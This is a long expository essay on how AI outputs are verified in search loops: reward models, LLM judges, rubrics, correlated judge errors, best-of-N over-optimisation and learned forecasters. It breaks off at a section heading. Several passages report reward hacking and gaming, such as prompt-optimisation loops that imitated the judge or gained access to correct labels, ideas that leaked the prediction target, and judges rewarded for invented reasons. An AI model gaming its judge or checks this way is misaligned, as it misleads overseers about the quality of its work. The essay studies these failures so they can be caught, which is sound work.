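A reward model scores an answer with a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, adjusting its weights until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. They usually use it for best-of-N, drawing N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that training a good reward model takes about as much computing as training an ordinary language model.

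A language model can also grade answers without special training. The prompt contains the problem and a proposed answer, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Such a judge takes minutes to set up, but its verdicts depend on how the prompt is worded. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models judged the same 1,920 programs under a strict and a lenient instruction. A one-word change made judges built on Llama and Mistral models go from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many.

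For a written proof, the judge lists the gaps and errors it finds, then gives a score. For a report or a spreadsheet, people often write a rubric, a list of separate criteria that the judge marks one at a time. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of how well models understand professional workbooks, uses yes-or-no criteria. The score is the share of criteria that an answer meets, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

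Alternatively, a language model can use examples of right and wrong answers to write small programs that tell them apart. The programs then judge the answers, so the same answer always gets the same verdict.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

A search only compares answers to the same problem. A judge can look accurate across many problems and still be of little use for this, because it may only be giving higher scores to answers on easy problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured this on AI-written repairs for bugs in real software. The judge scored a correct repair above an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could be for different bugs, but 75% of the time when both were for the same bug.

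*When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, the precision ceiling minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60% of a generator's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is right 60% of the time but has a gain of zero. When 144 pairs of models ran the loop with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted their improvement well.

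Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, probably because those answers resembled what they would have written. The tests covered 37 openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's largest systems.

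A reward model can accept a stronger model's wrong answers more often, as the HumanEval tests did, but changing the pass mark can correct for this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that, with a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the smaller 8B version. When each generator had its own pass mark, set so that 90% of its right answers passed, nine of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce. Setting the mark this way still requires someone to label a sample of each new generator's answers.

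The pass mark should also depend on how many attempts the search can make. As described earlier, filtering did harm when each bug had only one software repair. The paper's planning method, which learns from a small labelled sample, used no filter with one repair, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

Success in one subject also does not carry over to another. Weaver is a score that combines many reward models and language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, selecting answers by Weaver score gave a right answer for 86–93% of the problems, compared with about 81% when selecting by judges' votes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, selecting by Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, while a single verdict from one randomly chosen judge gave 46–49%.

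### When judges make the same mistakes

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. This is the reasoning behind panels of judges, but it fails if the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested panels drawn from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Each vote came from a judge picked at random, with repeats allowed. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Such an answer passes a single vote at least 75% of the time and a majority vote of nine at least 95% of the time. If only two of the eight judges accept a wrong answer, using nine votes instead of one cuts its chance of passing from 25% to about 5%. More votes therefore make the panel more likely to return the view most judges hold, whether or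 not that view is correct.

The table shows what nine votes did in each subject.

| Effect of nine votes instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 1.03 times as many | 1.07 times as many |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1.05 times as many | 0.75 times as many |
| Average precision ceiling | 71.7% and 71.8%, practically unchanged | from 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in success | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +4.8 points with 64 candidates |

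Repeated checks lower the precision ceiling when they help wrong answers more than right ones, which happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems. On GPQA, nine votes raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. The benefit grew from 1.2 points with four candidates to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. It is therefore worth collecting a few dozen labelled answers to check whether a panel would help before using one.

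The generator and judges in that experiment are now old. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used somewhat newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

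n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is zero, nine judges count as nine. If φ is 1, they count as one. On the main set of 1,000 items φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges were predicted to reach about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best judge scored 6.5 points higher than the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

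These figures probably make panels look worse than they would be on mathematics. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The best single judge also differed between sets, so someone choosing in advance wouldn't know which to pick. But Kohli found about the same number of independent votes on a task where judges chose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly better result for ten openly available judges, which were worth 3.5 independent ones. Two copies of a judge trained with different random seeds shared more errors than different models did on average, but using different families or prompts did not eliminate shared errors.

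### Models that check their own work

The easiest judge to set up is the generator itself, but early attempts at this went badly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers to planning problems and puzzles, and found that its performance often collapsed. Performance improved considerably when a reliable external program checked the answers instead. Most of that improvement remained even when they only asked GPT-4 to try again after each failure, without detailed criticism.

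Newer models check themselves without being asked. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older model families. This may explain why a separate round of self-checking adds so little for the newer models, since they have already corrected the mistakes they can notice.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, showed that training can make self-checking much more useful. They started with a familiar failure. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws. Their solution was to train the judge first:

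1. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The problems came from a pool of 17,503 competition problems.
2. A model learned to list the problems in each proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the predicted score and s the mathematician's.
3. A second judge, the meta-verifier, learned to check whether the listed problems really existed. Without it, the first judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons.
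4. A generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the honesty of the assessment 24%, so admitting an error earned more than hiding it.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to spot. Shao and colleagues therefore had the judge examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any objections. If enough objections held up, the proof got the low score, and if none did, it got full marks. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't give a figure.

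After training, the model ran in a large generate-and-test loop. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments before any revision. It then revised the 64 best proofs based on the objections raised, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped if a proof passed all 64 assessments. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

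If a proof must pass all 64 assessments, an error that the judge detects in only 5% of them has about a 4% chance of surviving, whereas a majority vote would almost certainly let it through. But a correct proof also has only about a 4% chance of passing if 5% of assessments raise a false objection, so the rule depends on the meta-verifier having trained the judge not to report flaws that don't exist. More assessments also don't help with errors that the model can never detect.

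The competition results are strong evidence because people marked them. Shao and colleagues also report that the model usually identified real faults in the proofs it failed to complete, so its assessments were a useful signal for when to keep searching. Their comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own judge scored the proofs. All the problems were also competition problems, for which the style of a good proof is well established. The results don't show how often the judge would catch the error in a research paper that depends on a subtle misuse of someone else's theorem.

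Self-checking can also work without extra training if it gives the model new information. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its finished documents into images and look at them before submitting. The images showed problems it couldn't detect from its code, such as a chart running off the slide. GPT-5 inspected its files in 97% of its work, up from 15%, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The rate at which experts preferred its work to the human professional's rose by five percentage points.

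### Grading professional work

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5 to reduce the need for expert reviewers. Like the experts, it compared a model's work with a human professional's. Two graders received full credit for agreement if they gave the same verdict, half credit if only one called a tie, and none if they chose opposite sides. On this measure, agreement averaged 65.7% between the automatic grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

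The small difference in raw agreement understates the gap, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Measured from that baseline, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that experts did. It did worse on work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that it favoured answers like its own. Agreement was highest on weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, but a search needs a grader that can choose between several good drafts from the same strong model.

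The experts' own disagreement limits what any judge can achieve here. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the experts preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of the ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them, for reasons such as needing internet access or having to judge sounds other than speech.

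Rubric judges agree with experts much more often. In *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, three experts and an automatic judge marked each criterion separately. By GDPval's measure of agreement, the judge agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. However, the judgments in the two benchmarks differ in kind. People can readily agree on whether a report includes last year's revenue while disagreeing about which of two reports is better.

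Small errors also add up when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a judge is right about each criterion 96.2% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it marks all 20 items on a rubric correctly only 46% of the time. Some of the judge's mistakes in *MKA* came from requiring exact wording where experts accepted an equivalent. Others came from reading the code of an interactive document without running it. A search that relied on a judge with these faults would discard good work that looked unusual.

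A rubric moves much of the difficult judgement from the grader to the person who writes the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Automatic scores matched human scores almost as often as human scores matched each other, but this comparison covered only ten assignments.

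Some of the newest models grade far more harshly than people do. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with the teaching assistants who had graded 56 student projects on a 100-point scale.

| Grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants' marks | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
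| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 took off 41 points on average, but its ranking was the closest to the teaching assistants'. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were the closest to theirs on average, but its ranking was the furthest from theirs. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring answer needs only the ranking, so it would do better with Opus. A loop that used the teaching assistants' pass mark would reject almost everything Opus graded. The comparison doesn't show whose marks were right, since the teaching assistants may have been generous, and the models used a slightly different rubric and had no results from running the students' code. It also covers projects by different students, which probably vary more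 than 20 drafts by one model would.

People can test a rubric before using it. *FinProBench* (2026), which covers financial work, checks that a rubric gives different scores to work known to differ in quality and that two independent graders get similar results. These tests would catch a vague rubric, but they are less likely to reveal what happens when a search produces hundreds of drafts and keeps the one that fits the rubric best.

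### Checks that a model writes from examples

Grading every candidate with a language model takes compute, and the verdict can change from one run to the next. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) instead used a language model to write the checks once, as a set of short Python functions. Their method starts with one model's answers to a collection of problems, with each answer labelled right or wrong. A language model proposes several sets of checks, and a program compares each set's verdicts with the labels. The language model is then given examples of wrong answers that passed and right answers that failed, and writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the program picks the set that best matches the labels, preferring smaller sets when the matches are similarly close.

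Developing a learned judge is itself a generate-and-test loop, in which candidate verifiers are tested against answers that experts have labelled. The expensive expert labelling happens at the start, and each verdict after that takes very little computing.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a verifier accepts most right answers and few of the answers it accepts are wrong. With GPT-5.4 writing the checks, F1 rose during the search from 39 to 80 on competition mathematics and from 47 to 80 on programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks reached 96 on a test of calling software functions. Claude Haiku 4.5's programming checks didn't improve. The final sets of checks contained one to six functions.

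When GPT-4.1 could run the checks on its drafts, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on a test of following instructions and from 36.7% to 43.3% on competition mathematics. The larger gain on instructions makes sense, because a short program can easily check, for example, whether an answer has the required number of paragraphs.

The functions themselves are a reason for caution. The best mathematics set compares the answer with a "reference answer", which nobody has for an unsolved problem. The best programming set includes a check for comments containing words such as "probably" and "maybe". Such comments may well be more common in GPT-4.1's bad programs, but deleting them wouldn't fix any bugs.

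The evaluation was also fairly lenient. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported the best of several runs, scored on the same labelled answers that had guided the search. They also tested the checks on another model's answers, but only on the same problems. Some sets of checks worked almost as well on those answers, but the F1 score of GPT-5.4's function-calling checks dropped from 85 to 50. A search on an unfamiliar problem would need checks that work on new problems as well as new answers.

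### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose 100 drafts vary in quality, and a judge's score for each is its quality plus an unrelated error. The draft with the highest score will probably be good, but the judge will probably also have overrated it. If quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score will be about 3.5 above average, and only half of that will come from quality. This happens even if the judge is unbiased, because choosing the highest score favors drafts with large positive errors as well as drafts of high quality.

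In this example, drawing more drafts still improves the winner. But if the judge occasionally gives a bad draft a very high score, as in the earlier example where a few wrong candidates scored 100, a large enough search will find such a draft, and the result can get worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of one large reward model as the true quality of answers, because asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, used those to pick the best of N answers, and then checked the large model's scores for the chosen answers. With the weaker of these small models, true quality rose at first and then fell as N increased, even though the small models' own scores kept rising.

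They plotted these results against a measure of how far selection moves the output away from what the generator normally writes. Rank all the generator's possible answers from 0 to 1 by their score. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of N falls at position u with density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The standard distance between the two distributions, called the KL divergence, is

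∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This distance is 0.64 for the best of four, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of answers. If d is the square root of the distance, the gain in true quality closely followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the judge. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value of d, which is four times the distance. If quality peaked at the best of 16, for example, the gain would return to zero at about the best of 4,200. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe.

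Recent work shows the same problem with language-model judges. In an experiment with 1,920 programs, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each problem and kept the one a judge rated highest. The judge's ratings of the winners exceeded their unit-test results by 0.59 when the model judged its own programs and by 0.38 when the larger Qwen3-8B judged them, even with the strict instruction.

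Having the judge solve the problem before scoring the programs reduced the excess, but only for judges that could solve it. For Qwen3-1.7B it made the excess worse, presumably because the model was comparing the programs with its own wrong solution. This remedy is therefore least useful on unfamiliar problems, where a search most needs a judge.

A loop can do more damage when it adapts to the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes loops in commercial use that rewrite a system's prompt, have a language model judge the results, and keep the changes that score well. Some of the changes that scored well imitated the judge's phrasing, and others gave the system access to the correct labels. Fixed rules that didn't depend on any model's judgement limited these problems.

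Rubrics can be exploited in a similar way. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) has a language model write rubrics for financial research, and one version it tested rewarded answers for listing many facts. That version did best on a benchmark whose expert-written rubrics also listed many facts that the question hadn't asked for. A search against either kind of rubric would tend to favour long answers full of irrelevant detail, even if the judge marked every criterion correctly.

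Using several reward models makes exploitation harder, since a bad answer has to score well with all of them. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites research that found this reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share some of their errors.

Two-stage checking also limits the damage from a judge's errors, because the judge only filters the drafts and an expert makes the final decision. Suppose a judge passes 40% of GPT-5's drafts on the GDPval tasks, and 60% of those would beat the human professional's work, up from 39% without the filter. Each draft that reaches the expert then takes about 11 minutes to generate, including time spent on rejected drafts, and 109 to review. The expected time to a success is (11 + 109)/0.6, or 200 minutes. That is 90 minutes less than without the judge, but far more than the 12 minutes needed with a perfect judge, which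 would make expert review unnecessary.

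## Learned judges of outcomes that arrive late

An expert could have checked any verdict in the previous section by looking at the work for an hour or two. But no expert can tell from a new play's script how many tickets it will sell. A theatre could train a model on its past productions to score new proposals. Each score would be a forecast that the theatre could check only by staging the play.

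### Internal and external properties

In *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, Cunningham (2023) distinguished internal from external properties to consider what online platforms would be able to detect. External properties include those that depend on a fact outside the message, such as who wrote it or whether a camera took the picture. People can check many of these facts today, for instance by phoning the supposed author. Adaptive search is harder when the deciding fact doesn't exist yet, as with next year's ticket sales.

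In his later post on verification, Cunningham treated internal properties as easy to check and external ones as hard to check. That is roughly right, although some internal properties are hard to check, as noted earlier, and some external ones are very easy. For example, a busy website can measure within minutes whether people click on an advertisement.

Cunningham's argument about forgery also applies to search. Suppose someone posting a banned picture has a copy of the platform's classifier and keeps altering the picture until it passes. If the property is internal, such as nudity, a better classifier leaves fewer mistakes to find, so the search takes longer. If the property is external, a better model of genuine photographs also helps the forger, who can use it to find and remove the signs of a fake. Cunningham expected forgers to win. OpenAI had released a detector for machine-written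 text in January 2023 and withdrawn it that July because it performed poorly.

A loop that revises a business plan until a learned judge approves it is in a similar position to the forger, even if nobody intends to deceive. The loop can add every visible feature that successful plans share without adding whatever made those plans succeed.

### What a forecaster needs

A learned judge needs enough cases with known outcomes to train on. A large theatre may have records of 300 productions, but a government deciding whether to leave a trade bloc has hardly any comparable cases.

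The link between features and outcomes also has to stay the same. In Cunningham's simple model of how it can change, a reader sees a signal s = q + p, where q is a document's quality and p is its polish. When polish takes effort, better work tends to have more of it, so s is a good guide to q. Once a language model can polish anything, weak documents look as good as strong ones. A judge trained on proposals that people wrote may therefore have learned to reward polish, which no longer distinguishes good proposals from bad.

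Finally, the new candidates have to resemble the old ones, and a search for novel candidates makes this less likely. Suppose the theatre has 100 proposals, of which 90 are ordinary revivals and ten are unlike anything it has staged. Both kinds make the same profit on average. For the revivals, profits have a standard deviation of $10,000 and the judge's forecast errors have a standard deviation of $5,000. For the unusual shows, profits have a standard deviation of $20,000, but the forecast errors have a standard deviation of $60,000 because the judge has no similar cases to learn from. The profits and errors all follow bell curves, and the errors are unrelated to the true profits.

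The revival the judge rates highest will have a forecast about $28,000 above average and will make about $22,000 more than average. The unusual show it rates highest will have a forecast about $97,000 above average but will make only about $10,000 more than average. The unusual show will have the higher forecast of the two about 98% of the time.

| How the theatre chooses | Average profit, compared with an average show |
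|---|---|
| Takes the highest forecast | about +$10,000 |
| First shrinks each forecast according to how unreliable it is | about +$22,000 |
| Finds out the true profit of all ten unusual shows and takes the best | about +$31,000, before the cost of finding out |

This is a case of the over-optimisation described earlier, made worse because the judge's errors are largest where it has the least training data. The guarantee that Dughmi and colleagues proved for two-stage checking assumes that a higher score never goes with worse odds, and that assumption fails here.

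Shrinking the forecasts fixes the ranking, but the theatre will then nearly always stage a revival. A judge whose forecasts account for its uncertainty makes the search conservative. To find the best unusual show, the theatre needs information that the judge doesn't have.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

For most kinds of proposal, nobody tries out enough examples to learn how well early ratings predict results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this for research ideas about language models. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea without revealing its source. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, which took 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing who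 or what had produced the ideas.

In an earlier study, experts rated the same ideas before anyone tried them. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Rating | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
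| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

All four ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. The model's ideas also had lower final averages, but there were so few ideas that this difference could be due to chance.

The early reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's ideas were impractical. Six called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, and one relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the result.

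A search that selects ideas by their early ratings needs those ratings to predict the later ones, and there was little sign that they did. The correlation between early and late overall ratings was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the model's. These estimates are rough, since a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with about 20 ideas in each group. The early and late ratings also came from different reviewers, whose disagreements would weaken any correlation. Still, a loop that kept the ideas with the highest early ratings would have favoured the model's ideas with no measurable benefit.

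All of these raters were people, so the study doesn't directly test learned judges. But a judge trained to imitate the early ratings would learn to predict what impresses reviewers. Learned judges may also have their own weaknesses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than experts do.

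### Training a judge on results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a judge on experimental results rather than reviewers' opinions. They collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and removed the results from the descriptions. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method won on more of the benchmarks, and let it search older papers for relevant findings. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was published after the model's training data ended.

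The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1, which had the same search tool but not the training. Wen and colleagues showed the system each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

They also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, and the system on 29 (64.4%). Even the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached only 60%. But the system beat the majority by only seven pairs, and with a sample of 45, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

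A new paper's own method usually beats the older methods it is compared with, so a judge could do well just by picking the newer one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same when the older method won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of superficial features that the system might be using, such as how specialised a method was. Across 289 of these, accuracy averaged 81% when the feature was more prominent in the winning method and 69% when it wasn't. The system may rely partly on such features, though some of them may actually correlate with success.

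The test most relevant to search used unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). The sample is too small to rule out chance, and if most of the ideas failed, a judge that always predicted failure might have done as well.

### The same kind of judge in less familiar fields

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,619 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. On 869 other pairs from the same kind of leaderboard, it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. As in the earlier work, inconsistent answers counted as wrong.

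These test pairs resembled the training pairs because they came from the same years. Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results published in 2024 or later. On those pairs, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The new pairs were probably harder for any model, partly because they included methods with very similar results, but the trained model also lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5. Its best variant, which learned to write out reasons before answering, reached 49.1%.

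Some of the skill did carry over. The same variant was right 67.5% of the time on pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied from several areas of AI. The results suggest that such a judge gets worse as cases get further from its training, though not that it becomes useless.

Most versions of the judge also learned to favour newer methods on pairs with a large gap in performance, and one began to justify its choices by calling a method "more recent" when the description contained no dates. Newer methods are often better, but this preference could cause trouble in a search for new methods, where every candidate is new and recency doesn't help tell good candidates from bad ones.

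Neither team used its judge to guide a search, so the results don't show how much time a judge would save in one. A judge that is right 77% of the time is clearly worth consulting when a team has two ideas and money to test only one. In a search, though, it would have to compare many candidates of similar quality, which was also difficult for the graders of professional work. Mule and colleagues' model was right on 86% of pairs with a medium gap in performance but on 71% of those with a small gap.

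### Running the experiment

In some fields, a loop can get the outcome sooner instead of forecasting it. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and reports the result. They used it to look for faster ways to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in predicting text, and to improve a method for training a model to solve mathematics problems.

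The search worked in rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. A language model with fixed weights wrote the first round, and the system tested every idea. In later rounds, some new ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and the rest had to differ from what the model had already tried. The share of combinations grew over time.

| | Starting method | Best found by the search | Best human result |
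|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the small model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from students in a Stanford course who were assigned the same problem. The 2.1-minute result came from a public contest in which experts have built on each other's work, and the search was still far from matching it.

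With GPT-5, searching with feedback from the experiments did much better than drawing the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas.

The search tested 800 training ideas in ten rounds, with 25 minutes of computing for each idea. Researchers in the earlier study spent 103 hours per idea, and at that rate 800 ideas would take about 40 years of full-time work. The two studies tested different kinds of ideas, but the difference in time is large enough to change which searches are possible.

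This check has errors too. Ideas that the system couldn't turn into working code counted as failures, whatever their merit. Of Sonnet's mathematics ideas, 84% ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. During development, some ideas gave the small model access to the text it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the scoring to prevent this. The 69.4% is also the best of 500 scores on one set of problems, so part of it may be luck.

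Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning ideas help larger models or work on other data. After a 25-minute run, researchers therefore still have to predict whether an idea will work at full size. That is probably easier than predicting whether it will work at all, and in AI research they can check the prediction with a few longer runs. A theatre can similarly test a play early by staging a reading for a small audience, but there is no comparably quick trial for a treaty.

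### Forecasting events and choosing actions

Language models have become good at forecasting world events, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June. Mule and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which models approached the accuracy of crowds of competitive human forecasters. Newer models are probably more accurate. Forecasting questions also meet the need for resolved cases, because thousands resolve every year.

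Someone choosing an action needs a forecast for each option. The theatre needs to know how full the house will be with and without a discount on tickets. It will do only one of these, so only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked.

A forecaster can be right about every kind of case that occurs and still give bad advice. Suppose half of the theatre's shows are weak and half are strong. Weak shows fill 30% of the seats at full price and 40% with a discount, while strong shows fill 75% and 80%. A discount therefore fills more seats for both kinds of show. But the manager mostly discounts shows she expects to struggle, so 90% of the weak shows get a discount and only 10% of the strong ones do.

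Discounted shows then fill

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%

of the seats on average, and full-price shows fill

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 75% = 70.5%.

A judge given only whether a show has a discount will forecast 44% for discounted shows and 70.5% for the others. Over many shows, both forecasts will be exactly right on average, but a theatre that used them to set prices would never offer a discount. If the judge were also given data on which shows were weak, its forecasts would lead the theatre to the right choice, but managers often act on information that is never recorded.

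Skill at forecasting events is therefore only weak evidence of skill at comparing actions. It shows that a system can find relevant facts and weigh them sensibly, which is necessary but not sufficient for good advice. Wen and colleagues' test is closer to what a search needs, because researchers had already run both methods in each pair on the same benchmarks, so both results were known. The theatre could get similar evidence by choosing at random which shows to discount. A general can't test war plans this way, and a wargame shows only how the rejected plan would do in the game.

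### Correcting a judge with a few real outcomes

A judge's owner can keep correcting it after training by comparing each forecast with the real result when it arrives. The easiest error to fix is a constant one. If a judge's forecasts of ticket sales are ten percentage points too high on average, a theatre can usually detect this after a few dozen shows and subtract ten points from every forecast. But this doesn't change how the judge ranks the shows, so the same show still comes first.

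Finding out whether the ranking is any good takes more outcomes. Suppose a judge picks the better of two options with probability a, and its owner wants an 80% chance of showing, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that it beats a coin. The number of resolved pairs she needs is roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a)))² / (a − 0.5)².

| Judge's true accuracy | Resolved pairs needed | Time at ten pairs a year |
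|---|---|---|
| 55% | 782 | 78 years |
| 60% | 194 | 19 years |
| 70% | 47 | 5 years |
| 77% | 25 | 2½ years |

An online shop can resolve 782 pairs in about a day. An organisation that makes ten comparable decisions a year could confirm that a judge is excellent, but not that it is slightly useful. These figures are optimistic because they assume that somebody learns how both options would have turned out. They also assume that the judge and the world stay the same while the results come in, but few companies will still be using the same model in 19 years.

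Checking a judge for rare disasters takes even more cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the plans it approves go badly wrong, its owner would need to see about 300 approved plans in a row without a disaster, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 5%.

The outcomes that do arrive are also a biased sample. If a theatre stages only the shows its judge likes, it will learn when a recommended show flops but never find out which rejected shows would have been hits. To find those hits, it would have to stage a few low-scoring shows chosen at random and accept that most will lose money. It should also try some of the most unusual proposals, because another 50 revivals would do little to reduce the judge's errors on shows unlike revivals.

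The outcome of a one-off decision arrives only after the choice is made, so beforehand the judge can only be tested on decisions that seem similar. A government considering a new kind of bank rescue could check how well a judge ranks past rescues at home and abroad. It would then have to decide whether those rescues were similar enough to the new one for the judge's record to apply, and it would have no resolved cases to check that decision against.

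## Whether a system can adapt without a cheap verifier

Governments sometimes improvise a bank rescue unlike any on record, and some of these rescues work. If people can do that, the claim that a loop adapts only where checks are cheap and reliable may be too strong. Premise 1, that a loop with fixed components can fit a new problem only through what it keeps from its trials, may be too strong as well. A model that gets a new problem right at the first attempt would be a counterexample, because it keeps nothing from any trial.

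### Right at the first attempt

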